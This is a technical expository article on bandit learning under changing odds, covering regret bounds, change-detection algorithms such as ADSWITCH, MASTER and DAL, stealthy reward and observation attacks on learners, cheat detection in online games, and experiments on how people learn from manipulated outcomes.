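Over a million hands, an efficient learner tries cautious play about 1,400 times, or once every 700 hands if she spaces the tries evenly. Even with Wald's test, she needs about 40 tries to tell a 60% chance of winning from a 40% chance with 5% error rates. Trying it more often reveals a change sooner but loses more hands if the change never happens.

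| Tries in a million hands | Wins lost to tries if nothing changes | Hands before she notices a change | Wins lost in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 140 | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 6,300 | 630 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 14,000 | 1,400 | 2,900 | 290 |

The middle row has the lowest total. The number of tries that minimizes the total grows with √T, but an efficient learner's tries grow only with log T. In a game of a billion hands, such a learner makes about 2,100 tries, so it could take 19 million hands to notice the change.

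Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that no learner can avoid this trade-off. Suppose a learner tries the worse arm N times on average in a game of T hands with fixed odds. Divide the game into periods of τ hands, and let the worse arm become the best one during a single period chosen at random. Call its new lead δ, and let α be the KL divergence between its old and new results. The argument then has three steps:

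1. The learner tries this arm about Nτ/T times in an average period, so the divergence between the changed and unchanged games is about αNτ/T.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the change can therefore raise the probability of anything the learner does in that period by at most √(αNτ/(2T)).
3. If τ = 8T/(9αN), this limit is 2/3. Apart from the few tries it would have made anyway, the learner plays the improved arm on at most two thirds of the period on average, so it loses at least

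δτ/3 = (8/27) · δT/(αN).

If N is of order log T, the loss is of order T/log T. The paper gives the constant as 32/27, but Pinsker's inequality supports only 8/27. With 1,400 tries in a million hands, the formula guarantees a loss of about 260 wins, far less than the 2,900 in the table. The figure is lower partly because the formula applies to every possible learner, including one that switches arms on weak evidence.

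N is also the learner's regret in the fixed game divided by the gap between the arms. The formula therefore implies that the product of the regrets in the fixed and changing games is at least of order T, so a learner can't keep both below order √T. SAPO's regrets can be of order log T and order √(T log T) only because they are measured against the best single arm.

### Regret against a moving target

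Dynamic regret compares the learner with a player who uses the best arm on every hand:

Σ [max over a of μ_t(a) − μ_t(a_t)],

where μ_t(a) is arm a's mean reward on hand t, and a_t is the arm the learner plays. In the midnight example, a player who stays bold all evening does as well as the best single arm, but her dynamic regret grows by 0.2 on every hand after midnight.

No learner can keep dynamic regret low against every possible sequence. Suppose the dealer tosses a coin before each hand to decide which of two ways of playing will win. The comparison player wins every hand, while any learner wins half on average. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) notes that a bound on dynamic regret requires some restriction on how the environment changes.

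One restriction is on L, the number of times the odds change. Another is on the total variation V, which adds up the size of each change:

V = Σ max over a of |μ_t(a) − μ_{t−1}(a)|.

The change at midnight has L = 1 and V = 0.2. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi analyze total variation in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014). They call the limit on V a variation budget. The environment can stay within it by making a few sudden changes or by drifting slowly.

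Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case rates with K arms are

- √(K(L+1)T) if the odds change L times;
- √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if the total variation is V.

Both rates follow from the fact that a learner can lose on the order of √(Kτ) over τ hands with fixed odds. L changes can divide the game into L + 1 equal stretches, each as hard as a new game, which gives the first rate. For the second, suppose the best arm changes every τ hands and leads by only about √(K/τ), too little for the learner to find it before the next change. These changes add up to a variation of about (T/τ) · √(K/τ), which cannot exceed V, so V limits how short the stretches can be.

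With two arms and a million hands, the first rate gives about 4,700 for ten sudden changes of 0.2 each, and the second gives about 17,300. If the odds instead change slightly on every hand, for a total of 0.2, the first rate exceeds a million and is useless, but the second gives about 8,800.

The learner loses little by not knowing when the changes occur. If she knew, she could restart a good algorithm at each change. Luo, Diakonikolas and Wang (2019), in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory*, compare the two cases for a learner who sees the result of every arm, and knowing the change times improves the bound only by a logarithmic factor. The standard bounds for bandit feedback with and without this knowledge differ by a similar factor.

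### Forgetting old results

A player who averages all of an arm's results may also be slow to react when the arm she is playing changes. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms over 10,000 hands. The first won 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third won 40%, except between hands 3,000 and 5,000, when it won 90%. The upper-confidence-bound rule found the improved arm quickly, because it had tried that arm so rarely that the arm's margin for uncertainty was still wide. But it took a very long time to return to the first arm. After 2,000 hands at 90%, the third arm needs roughly 8,000 more at 40% before its average falls to 50%, and only 5,000 hands were left.

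They analyze two rules for forgetting old results. After each hand, the discounted rule multiplies the weight of every past result by γ, a number slightly below 1. The sliding-window rule uses only the last τ hands. Under both rules, a dropped arm's past results gradually lose influence, so its margin for uncertainty widens until the learner tries it again. In the simulation, both rules responded to the changes much sooner than the ordinary rule, and they also tracked an arm whose odds rose and fell smoothly.

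A short window makes the learner explore again too often, while a long one makes her slow to react. For ten changes in a million hands, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 2,350 hands. With that window and a gap of 0.1, the main terms of their upper bound on wrong-arm plays come to about two thirds of all hands. A window of 14,000 hands would reduce this to just over a quarter, but the learner would have to know the gap to choose it. If changes occur at a constant rate, her dynamic regret grows in proportion to T, however well she chooses the window.

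A simpler method is to restart from scratch on a schedule. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) does this in a pricing problem by dividing the game into batches of equal length and restarting the same algorithm in each. The regret in a batch is the algorithm's ordinary regret against the best fixed action, plus the amount by which that action falls short because conditions changed during the batch.

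*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that versions of the upper-confidence-bound rule with discounting, a sliding window or periodic restarts all achieve the best possible order of worst-case regret for a given variation budget. But the learner must choose beforehand how fast to forget, and the best speed depends on how much the odds will change. She also forgets just as quickly during long periods when nothing changes. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) notes that in problems more complex than ordinary bandits, these three methods had at best achieved regret of order L^(1/3) · T^(2/3), even when L was known. With L = 10 changes in T = 1,000,000 hands, this is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(LT).

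### Restarting when a check finds a change

The learner could instead keep all her results until she detects a change. She can use a test such as CUSUM to monitor the arm she is playing, but she needs extra tries of the other arms to monitor them. It is hard to decide how many to make when she doesn't know how often the odds will change.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, solved this problem with ADSWITCH, an algorithm whose regret is within logarithmic factors of √(K(L+1)T) and which doesn't need L as an input. The learner starts with all arms in a "good" set and plays them in rotation. When an arm's average falls clearly behind, she removes it from the set and records the gap. From time to time, she tries each removed arm again, enough times to detect a change of a particular size. If any arm's results have changed enough, she puts all the arms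 back and starts over.

Auer, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain the schedule in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information*. Detecting a change of size d takes about 1/d² tries, so large changes need only short checks. Small changes need long checks, but the learner can wait longer before making them because she loses less per hand while a small change goes unnoticed. She can ignore a change smaller than an arm's recorded gap, since that change alone can't make the arm the best.

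On each hand, ADSWITCH therefore starts a check for a change of size d with a probability proportional to d · √(ℓ/(KT)), where ℓ is one more than the number of restarts so far. The table gives the schedule of these checks for a removed arm before the first restart, with two arms and a million hands.

| Size of change | Hands between checks, on average | Tries in each check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 4 |
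| 0.25 | 5,700 | 16 |
| 0.125 | 11,300 | 64 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. In the actual algorithm, checks are about 28 times as long and nearly four times as far apart.

A change of size d puts the removed arm ahead by at most d, so the learner loses at most about d · √(KT/ℓ)/d = √(KT/ℓ) wins while she waits for the right check, whatever the size of the change. Summed over all the changes, this is of order √(KLT). The checks themselves add a similar amount. Each loses at most about d · 1/d² = 1/d wins, and checks for smaller changes lose more but are proportionally rarer. Every restart increases ℓ, so the learner checks more often after the game has changed several times. Auer and colleagues show that false alarms are very unlikely, so they rarely speed up the schedule.

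Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, can adapt many algorithms designed for fixed odds to changing odds. It runs the original algorithm and starts new copies at random times, some scheduled to run for more hands than others. A new copy has no past results, so it tries arms that the older copies have dropped. Short copies start more often and check for large changes, while long ones check for small changes. The learner always follows the active copy with the shortest scheduled run, so a long check can't delay the discovery of a large change.

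MASTER detects changes using the original algorithm's optimistic forecasts. For the upper-confidence-bound rule, the forecast is the highest sum of an arm's average and its margin. While the odds stay fixed, this forecast is very likely to be at least the best arm's true mean, and after t hands the forecasts' average exceeds the learner's average earnings by only about 1/√t. MASTER restarts if a new copy earns clearly more than the older forecast, since some arm must have improved, or if earnings fall too far below the forecasts, since some arm must have become worse.

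MASTER achieves the better of the optimal rates for L and V without knowing either, including in many problems where actions affect later situations. However, *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's alarm doesn't go off in games of practical length.

### Changes that need no detection

ADSWITCH's bound depends on the total number of changes in the odds, but many changes don't affect what the player should do. A new deck may raise the odds of winning by the same amount for bold and cautious play, or improve the worse of the two without making it the better one. Even a change in which one is better may be too brief to matter.

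Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only "significant shifts", which are changes that leave the learner with no safe arm. With K arms, an arm stops being safe once its total shortfall from the best arm, over some stretch of n hands since the last significant shift, is at least about √(Kn).

Suppose bold play has been the better of two arms, and then cautious play has a 0.1 higher chance of winning each hand for 150 hands. A bold player wins 15 fewer hands on average in that time, which is below the threshold of √(2 × 150), or about 17, so bold play remains safe. It would stop being safe if the lead lasted 200 hands. A learner couldn't reliably detect such a small lead in 150 hands.

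Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, also brings removed arms back for occasional replays. But it adds up the differences between arms instead of testing whether each arm's own odds have changed, so it doesn't restart when all the odds rise or fall together. At 10,000 hands after its last restart, it begins a 64-hand replay with probability 1/800 and a 1,024-hand replay with probability 1/3,200. It restarts only when it has rejected every arm.

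META's regret is of order √(K(L̃+1)T) times logarithmic factors, where L̃ is the number of significant shifts. If only four of a hundred changes are significant, the square root is about 4.5 times smaller than if all hundred were. But the main theorem includes a factor of log³ T, which is about 2,600 for a million hands, so the bound guarantees nothing in a game of that length. The paper also describes a version with smaller logarithmic factors. In *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022), Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić independently proved a related result for an algorithm whose regret depends only on how often the best arm changes.

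A player who settles for a good-enough win rate still has to monitor for changes. Suppose she is content to win at least 45% of hands and counts only her shortfall below that rate. If the odds are fixed and at least one way of playing wins that often, she can keep her total shortfall below a constant, however long she plays. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that this is generally impossible when the odds can change at unknown times.

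### Hostile and innocent changes

Suppose bold play wins 50% of hands, drops to 35% for 500 hands, and then returns to 50%. A cheating dealer may have used a stacked deck for those 500 hands, or the casino may have used a worn spare deck while cleaning the usual one. If both explanations predict the same results, the player can't tell from the results which is true.

Qian and Wei (2026) make the same point about the theoretical categories in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*. A fixed environment with a few brief corruptions looks exactly like a changing environment with about twice as many changes, because each corruption creates one change when it begins and another when it ends. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) also treats change as a kind of error. In linear bandits,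 rewards depend linearly on an unknown parameter, and the paper converts the problem of a changing parameter into one in which the learner's model is slightly wrong.

If the player's winnings and losses are real, she may not need to know why the odds changed. She should play cautiously while bold play wins only 35% of the time, whether the cause is a cheat or a worn deck. But if the odds are the same and only the reports are false, bold play is still the better choice, and she should ignore the apparent change.

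The cause of the changes also matters if they respond to what the learner does. In a construction by Qian and Wei, one arm always has a loss of 1/2. The other usually has a loss of 1, but drops to 0 for short spells when the learner is unlikely to try it. An adaptive adversary ends each spell as soon as the learner discovers it. With S changes over T hands, ordinary regret times dynamic regret must then be at least of order ST. Over a million hands with 100 changes, a learner that keeps its ordinary regret to order √T, or 1,000, must have dynamic regret of order 100,000 or more. A learner that aims only for low dynamic regret can achieve order 10,000.

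An oblivious adversary can't end a spell early, so the learner can benefit from what it finds. Suppose a simpler version of this game has one good spell in every 1,000 hands. A learner that tries the second arm on 3.2% of hands finds the spell after about 32 hands on average. If the spell lasts more than about 63 hands, the gains from the rest of it make up for the losses from exploring. Qian and Wei's algorithm learns whether to explore in this way or stay with the arm that is best overall. It keeps both kinds of regret to their optimal order, up to logarithmic factors, against any oblivious adversary, provided the losses contain no noise and the learner knows the number of changes in advance. Nobody has yet achieved this without those two assumptions.

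The player can also detect an adversary by how he reacts to her discoveries. Suppose that without an adversary, good spells end at random and last 500 hands on average. The chance that a spell ends on the next hand after she discovers it is then 1 in 500, and the chance that this happens with two spells in a row is 1 in 250,000. Noisy results would make the start and end of a spell harder to identify, so she would need more spells to reach the same confidence.

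She can also test whether the odds depend on her stakes without knowing the odds or how they are changing. Before each hand, she tosses a coin to choose between a high and a low stake. If the odds don't depend on her stakes, half of her losses and half of her wins should come on high-stake hands, however the odds change during the evening. Suppose the dealer gives her a 50% chance of winning at low stakes and 40% at high stakes. About 55% of her losses and 44% of her wins will then come at high stakes. Each hand yields a divergence of 0.005, so Wald's test with 5% error rates needs about 520 hands on average, twice as many as if she knew that the honest odds were even.

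A positive result shows that her stakes affect the outcomes, but it doesn't prove that the dealer is cheating, because she may play worse when more money is at stake. And a dealer who changes the odds on a schedule he fixed in advance will pass the test. Algorithms such as ADSWITCH and META still limit how much those changes can make her lose, because their guarantees depend on how the odds change, not on why he changes them.

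## Simulated tests of detectors against deceptive environments

Many of the guarantees for algorithms such as ADSWITCH and META are vacuous for the number of rounds a person could play in an evening, or even in a lifetime. Simulations can show how these methods perform in games of ordinary length, and can also test detectors with no proven guarantees.

The number of runs limits what a simulation can show. If a detector catches the dealer in all of 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%. If it raises no alarm in 4,000 runs, its true alarm rate is almost certainly below one in a thousand.

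### MASTER at practical game lengths

MASTER, Wei and Luo's method for changing odds, restarts when the learner's earnings differ too much from its optimistic forecasts. Gerogiannis and two co-authors worked out how large the difference must be. MASTER has two tests, and in the one that is easier to trigger, the average forecast over t rounds must exceed the average reward by at least

18 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) / √t,

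where δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. In a game of 100,000 rounds, this is never less than 11.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, and the alarm can't sound whatever the dealer does.

The other test has a threshold three times as high and can't fire in a game of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, which would take more than 2,300 years at a hand a minute. By the same formula, the easier test can't fire before about 80 million rounds. Both figures are for the most favorable cases. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion rounds.

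MASTER's regret bound has the same problem. For a million rounds, it allows a loss of at least 1.4 billion, although the largest possible loss is a million. The bound is useful only in games of more than 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that an error in Wei and Luo's analysis invalidates the published proof. The guarantee may still be true, but it needs a new proof.

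Gerogiannis and his co-authors ran 4,000 simulations of each setting, each with five arms and 100,000 rounds. They compared MASTER with a method that Lilian Besson and three co-authors published in 2022, which tests each arm's rewards for a change in their mean and regularly forces the learner to try every arm. In the setting with large changes, each change moved the means of a random number of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. In the setting with small changes, the worst arm became the best by only 0.005 to 0.05. The table shows how many changes each method declared on average.

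| Actual changes | MASTER | Besson's method, large changes | Besson's method, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 0 | 27.4 | 6.7 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |

MASTER declared none in either setting. When the changes were large, its regret was close to that of a learner that forgot everything with 5% probability in each round. MASTER keeps starting new copies of its basic algorithm, and without a working alarm these amount to random restarts.

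Besson's method missed most of the small changes. These misses were less serious because a learner that overlooks a lead of 0.05 loses at most 0.05 per round. When there were 1,000 changes, only about 100 rounds apart, the method also missed most of the large ones.

Two simpler detectors that never forced the learner to try neglected arms did even better. This result is compatible with the argument that a learner must keep trying an arm to notice that it has improved. Large changes often affected several of the five arms at once, and in the other setting the arms began with such similar payoffs that the learner would have kept playing them all anyway. A dealer who improved only an arm that the learner had clearly abandoned would be much harder for these detectors to catch.

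### Testing rewards instead of regret bounds

*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a general method, Detection Augmented Learning. The learner can use any good algorithm for fixed odds, and adds a schedule of forced tries and a detector that monitors the rewards from particular arms. When the detector finds a change, the learner discards everything and starts again.

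One of their detectors, the generalized likelihood ratio test, considers every way of splitting an arm's record of n rewards into an earlier part and a later part. If the earlier part has k rewards, it calculates

k · KL(earlier mean, overall mean) + (n − k) · KL(later mean, overall mean),

and sounds the alarm if any split gives more than ln(n^(3/2)/δ). In the simulations, δ was 1/√T. Suppose bold play wins 60% of hands and then drops to 40%, in a game of 50,000 hands. The detector needs about 380 bold hands on each side of the change. Wald's test could tell 60% from 40% in about 40 hands, but only because the player gave it both figures and accepted a 5% risk of error.

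In the main simulations, the learner had 100 arms and played 50,000 rounds. Changes came at random, on average every 76, 660 or 5,740 rounds, depending on the setting. DAL had the lowest dynamic regret in every simulation, including some in which the odds drifted gradually. It also did best on nine sets of real data, one of which recorded how fast a processor ran under 11 settings for loading data in advance. The competing methods included some that were given the amount of change in advance.

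These results come from DAL's designers and average only 15 runs per setting, although the advantage held across very different problems. They may also be weak evidence about forced exploration. In some of the simulated games, rewards depended linearly on ten unknown numbers, so forced exploration had to cover only ten arms. Under Gerogiannis and colleagues' formula, these forced tries would occur at the start and again after about 166,000 rounds, long after the game had ended. The detector also monitored the arms that the learner chose for itself, and in these games those choices must have supplied nearly all the evidence.

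The 2026 paper extends the method to nine kinds of bandit problem and adds a version that learns which arms are most worth testing, which shortened the delay before an alarm. Gerogiannis and colleagues state that DAL's guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. It also doesn't cover a dealer who responds to the learner. In the basic version, the forced tries follow a fixed rotation, so a dealer who knew the schedule could restore the honest odds only on those hands.

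### A test for falsified rewards

A detector that looks for changes can also catch an attacker who falsifies rewards, if the false rewards make an arm's record inconsistent. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies an attacker who wants the learner to play an inferior "target" arm on nearly every round. The attacker sees which arm the learner has played and can alter its reward before the learner sees it. The total size of these alterations must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

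The learner defends itself with a test of homogeneity, which asks whether all of an arm's rewards could have come from one distribution. After each reward, it calculates the arm's average so far and draws an interval around it. After n rewards from that arm, the interval extends in both directions by

β(n) = σ · √[(2/n) · ln(π²Kn²/(3δ))],

where σ measures the spread of single rewards, K is the number of arms and δ is the false alarm rate. If the odds are fixed and nobody has falsified anything, the arm's true mean should lie in all of its intervals. The alarm sounds when no single value does.

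Suppose there are ten arms, σ is 0.1 and δ is 5%. One arm's true reward is about 1.0 each time. The attacker leaves that arm's first reward unchanged and lowers its later rewards to 0.2.

| Reward seen | Average so far | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.64 to 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.62 |

The alarm sounds at the fourth reward, because the last interval ends below the point where the first one starts.

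The formula for β(n) keeps false alarms rare even though the learner runs the test after every round. In an honest game, the chance that an arm's true mean lies outside its nth interval is at most 6δ/(π²Kn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so these chances add up to at most δ/K for each arm and δ for all K arms together. The probability that the learner ever accuses an honest environment is therefore at most δ.

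Wang and colleagues tested the detector against the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues. They ran games with 10 arms over 10,000 rounds and with 30 arms over 20,000 rounds, repeating each 20 times, with σ at 0.1 and δ at 5%. The learner used either a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule or ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. The detector caught the attack with high probability in both games. Against the upper-confidence-bound learner, it usually raised the alarm soon after the learner had played every arm once, because the attack pulled the averages down abruptly. The timing of the alarms varied more with ε-greedy.

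The conditions favored the test because the arms' true means had a standard deviation of 1, ten times the noise in a single reward, so the attacker often needed to make large alterations. In card games, the noise in wins and losses is much larger relative to the differences between ways of playing.

### When the falsification stays hidden

The result depends heavily on the first reward the learner sees. The interval around that reward never moves, so later averages for the same arm can't fall much more than β(1) below it without setting off the alarm. With ten arms and the settings above, β(1) is 0.36. If the first reward exceeds the target arm's true mean by more than 0.36, the attacker can't make the first arm look worse than the target for long without setting off the alarm.

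Suppose the first reward is 0.1 above this threshold and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. According to a bound by Wang and colleagues, an attacker who stays hidden can almost never get the upper-confidence-bound learner to play the target arm more than about 750 times or 30 times the total amount he alters, whichever is larger. To get 9,000 plays, he would have to alter the rewards by at least 300 in total. If the first reward is instead 0.1 below the threshold, another of their results shows that he can get at least 9,800 plays with a probability of about 95%, and the total he needs to alter grows only with log T. In their simulations, the hidden attack also worked when the first reward's lead over the target was 20% smaller than β(1) and failed when it was 20% larger.

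The attacker does not have this problem with the other non-target arms. He has already seen one reward from the first arm, so he lowers the first reward from each of these arms well below it, then subtracts the same amount from every later reward on that arm. The altered rewards still look like independent draws from one distribution, only with a lower mean.

In this attack, the attacker leaves the first reward unchanged because he has nothing to compare it with yet. An attacker who already knew roughly the target arm's typical reward could subtract a constant amount from the first reward too, and it would then offer no protection.

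The card player is even worse off. With two ways of playing, and wins counted as 1 and losses as 0, β(1) is about 1.6. This is more than the difference between a win and a loss, so no first result can exceed the threshold. If the dealer falsifies two in five of her bold wins from the first hand, as in the earlier example, the test will flag him no more often than it would an honest dealer.

Some learners are vulnerable whatever their first reward. Wang and colleagues construct an algorithm that learns efficiently when rewards are unaltered but follows special instructions when it receives certain exact reward values. An attacker who knows the code can control it by altering 14 rewards in a game of 10,000 rounds, with little risk of triggering an alarm. Nobody would use such an algorithm deliberately, but the example shows that efficient learning alone doesn't prevent a hidden attack.

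### Finding cheats among many players

A test of homogeneity misses a constant fraud because it doesn't compare the arm's rewards with an outside standard. Companies that run online games may have such a standard, because they know how well each player has done against others in the past. Chapel, Botvich and Malone (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Cheating Detection in Online Games*, use simulations to test whether companies with that record can identify cheaters from results alone.

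Each simulated player i has a skill πᵢ and beats player j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). A cheat can multiply his skill by a factor θ when he faces a stronger opponent. In tournaments with three cheats, θ was 5, 10 or 20. These values make the cheating blatant, since a cheat would win about 83%, 91% or 95% of games against someone barely stronger than himself.

One test assumes that the company knows everyone's true skill. It calculates how many games each player should win and flags anyone who wins significantly more. The other test estimates skill and θ together from the results, and flags players whose θ is clearly above 1. It identifies stronger opponents using skills estimated from an earlier tournament without cheaters. The table shows the share of cheaters that each test caught in 500 repetitions with three cheaters.

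| Players | Games between each pair | Games per player | Caught, skills known | Caught, skills estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 95 | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 190 | 100% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 100% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 80 | 1,520 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 60.2% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 70.1% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 40 | 160 | 76.1% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 80 | 320 | 83.7% | 99.7% |

In the 20-player tournaments, detection is much worse when the company doesn't know the players' skills. With 95 games per player, it misses two cheats in five, compared with almost none when it knows the skills. With only five players, three of whom cheat, the result reverses. Chapel and colleagues suggest that the cheats interfere with each other, so the weakest of them may not win many more games than he should. The test that estimates θ probably does better here because it separately analyses the games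 in which a player could have cheated, much as the card player gains by testing only the high-stake hands.

In these tournaments with 20 players, the test flagged under 1% of honest players when it used estimated skills and almost none when it used known skills. These rates were low partly because the honest players lost to the cheats, which made them look less suspicious. In tournaments without cheats, the test with known skills flagged about 2.5% of players. If 100 out of 10,000 players cheat and the test catches them all, a false alarm rate of 2.5% means that it also flags about 250 honest players, so fewer than three in ten of the flagged players are cheats. Chapel and colleagues expected that a company would probably use such a test as one factor among several.

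If a player also cheated in the earlier tournament and the company takes those results as his true skill, the test with known skills will find nothing unusual when he keeps winning at the same rate. That test can also flag an honest player who has improved quickly. The test that estimates θ allows for improvement, but only if the company can guess in which games a cheat would use his advantage.

### Attackers who adjust to the detector

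Jun's attack and the simulated game cheats took no account of the detector. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulations, the attacker knows the probabilities of what the learner should see and limits how far it changes them, like the hidden dealers described earlier. The learner has to balance a pole on a cart, hold a pendulum upright, or move a one-legged or two-legged body forward. The attacker falsifies what the learner sees of its own position and movement, and the learner doesn't see its true reward.

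The detector was trained on honest runs to score how unusual each step looked. A CUSUM rule added up the scores, with its alarm threshold set so that about 3% of honest episodes triggered it. The table shows how often it flagged episodes in each case, out of 1,000. The unconstrained and constrained attacks have the same limit on the size of each alteration, but only the constrained attack also has to stay close to the expected observations.

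| Task | Honest | Unconstrained attack | Constrained attack | Constrained attack's harm, as a share of the unconstrained one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | over 99% |
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | 66% |
| Two-legged body | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| One-legged body | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 71% |

On the cart task, the learner scored 500 without an attack, 9 under the unconstrained attack and 11 under the constrained one, so staying hidden barely reduced the damage. In the other tasks, it reduced the damage by about a third. When Franzmeyer and colleagues tried the mirror-image attack described earlier, the detector flagged about 3% of the episodes, the same rate as for honest ones.

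Training the learner to tolerate false observations was a poor substitute for detecting them. One common method adds random noise to the learner's observations. It improved the learner's results under attack by 61% on average when the attack's alterations were small, but by only 15% when they were four times as large.

The low detection rates in the table apply to an attacker who knows the detector well. The researchers tuned the constraint in each task to this detector's sensitivity, and a different or secret detector might have caught more. The detector also missed a possible clue, which was the absence of alarms. In the two-legged task, it flagged 3.1% of honest episodes but none under the constrained attack. A learner that kept an honest record of its history and counted alarms would have only about a 4% chance of seeing none in 100 honest episodes. The attacker may have made the movements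 look too regular, and a test for unusually normal behavior could have exposed the attack.

### What people saw in the same attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues also asked ten graduate-level students to watch short clips of the pendulum and the cart. The students first saw a video of each system running without an attack, then judged whether each clip showed the same system. They didn't know the study was about attacks.

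The students marked as different 81% of clips under the unconstrained attack, 32% of those under the constrained attack, and 34% of the honest clips. The difference between the last two figures wasn't significant, so the researchers concluded that the students couldn't distinguish the constrained attack from honest behavior.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The published percentages are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that nine people each judged six clips of every kind in each task. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so the students could have been 11 points more likely to suspect an attacked clip than an honest one. The true margin is probably wider, because the same few people made all the judgments. The clips were also short, with only ten frames for the cart. The study shows that people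 notice crude falsification more easily than careful falsification, but a study of this size would usually miss even a ten-point rise in suspicion caused by careful falsification.

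## Experiments with people whose outcomes were manipulated

The students who judged those clips only watched, but in other experiments people make the choices themselves, for about a hundred rounds, while researchers study how each result affects the next choice. These experiments show more about how people treat results they already distrust than about whether people would begin to distrust results without a warning.

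### Blaming the bandit

People often learn differently from good results than from bad ones. Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, suspected that this depends partly on whom people hold responsible for the result. The researchers ran two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, who imagined they were mining for gold. In each round, participants picked one of two mines and found either gold or worthless rocks. One mine was richer. For example, it might yield gold 70% of the time and the other 30%. But a hidden agent sometimes determined the result, whichever mine they picked. Depending on the part of the game, the agent was a bandit who left rocks, a tycoon who left gold, or someone who made the result random. Participants knew which agent was around, but not whether he had acted in any particular round.

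People learned more from gold than from rocks when the bandit was around, and more from rocks when the tycoon was. This makes sense because gold in the bandit's territory must have come from the mine, while rocks may have come from the bandit, so they are weaker evidence about the mine.

A Bayesian model determines how large the discount should be. Let V be the participant's estimate of the chance that a mine yields gold, and let r be the latest result, 1 for gold and 0 for rocks. The update is

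new V = V + α · ψ · (r − V),

where α is the learning rate and ψ is the probability that the result came from the mine itself. If the bandit acts in a fraction λ of rounds, Bayes' rule gives, after rocks,

ψ = (1 − λ)(1 − V) / [(1 − λ)(1 − V) + λ].

Suppose V is 0.70, λ is 30% and α is 0.2, and the participant finds rocks. The chance that the bandit stayed away and the mine produced rocks is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance that the bandit left the rocks is 0.30. ψ is therefore 0.21/0.51, or 0.41. Someone who ignored the bandit would lower her estimate by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, to 0.56. The model lowers it by only 41% of that amount, to 0.64.

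| Who is around | Result | Chance that it came from the mine | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Rocks | 1 | 0.56 |
| Nobody | Gold | 1 | 0.76 |
| Bandit | Rocks | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Bandit | Gold | 1 | 0.76 |
| Tycoon | Rocks | 1 | 0.56 |
| Tycoon | Gold | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The discount is just large enough to offset the bandit's effect on the learner's estimate. When he is present, a 70% mine yields gold in only 49% of rounds, so a learner who ignored him would estimate about 0.49. With the discount, the upward and downward steps in the estimate balance at 0.70.

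But she doesn't need this correction to choose the better mine, because the bandit robs both equally often. The 30% mine now yields gold in 21% of rounds, and the better mine in 49%. She needs the corrected figure only to compare the mine with something the bandit can't rob, such as a job in town.

Someone who overestimates how often the bandit acts will overrate the mine. In this model, her estimate settles at the share of gold she sees divided by 1 − λ, where λ is now her own belief about how often he acts. If she thinks he acts in half the rounds, she will conclude that the mine would yield gold 98% of the time without him.

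According to a summary in *Psychological Science*, which published the study, people learned less from a result when they believed the agent had intervened, but they still learned something. This was true whether or not they knew how often he intervened.

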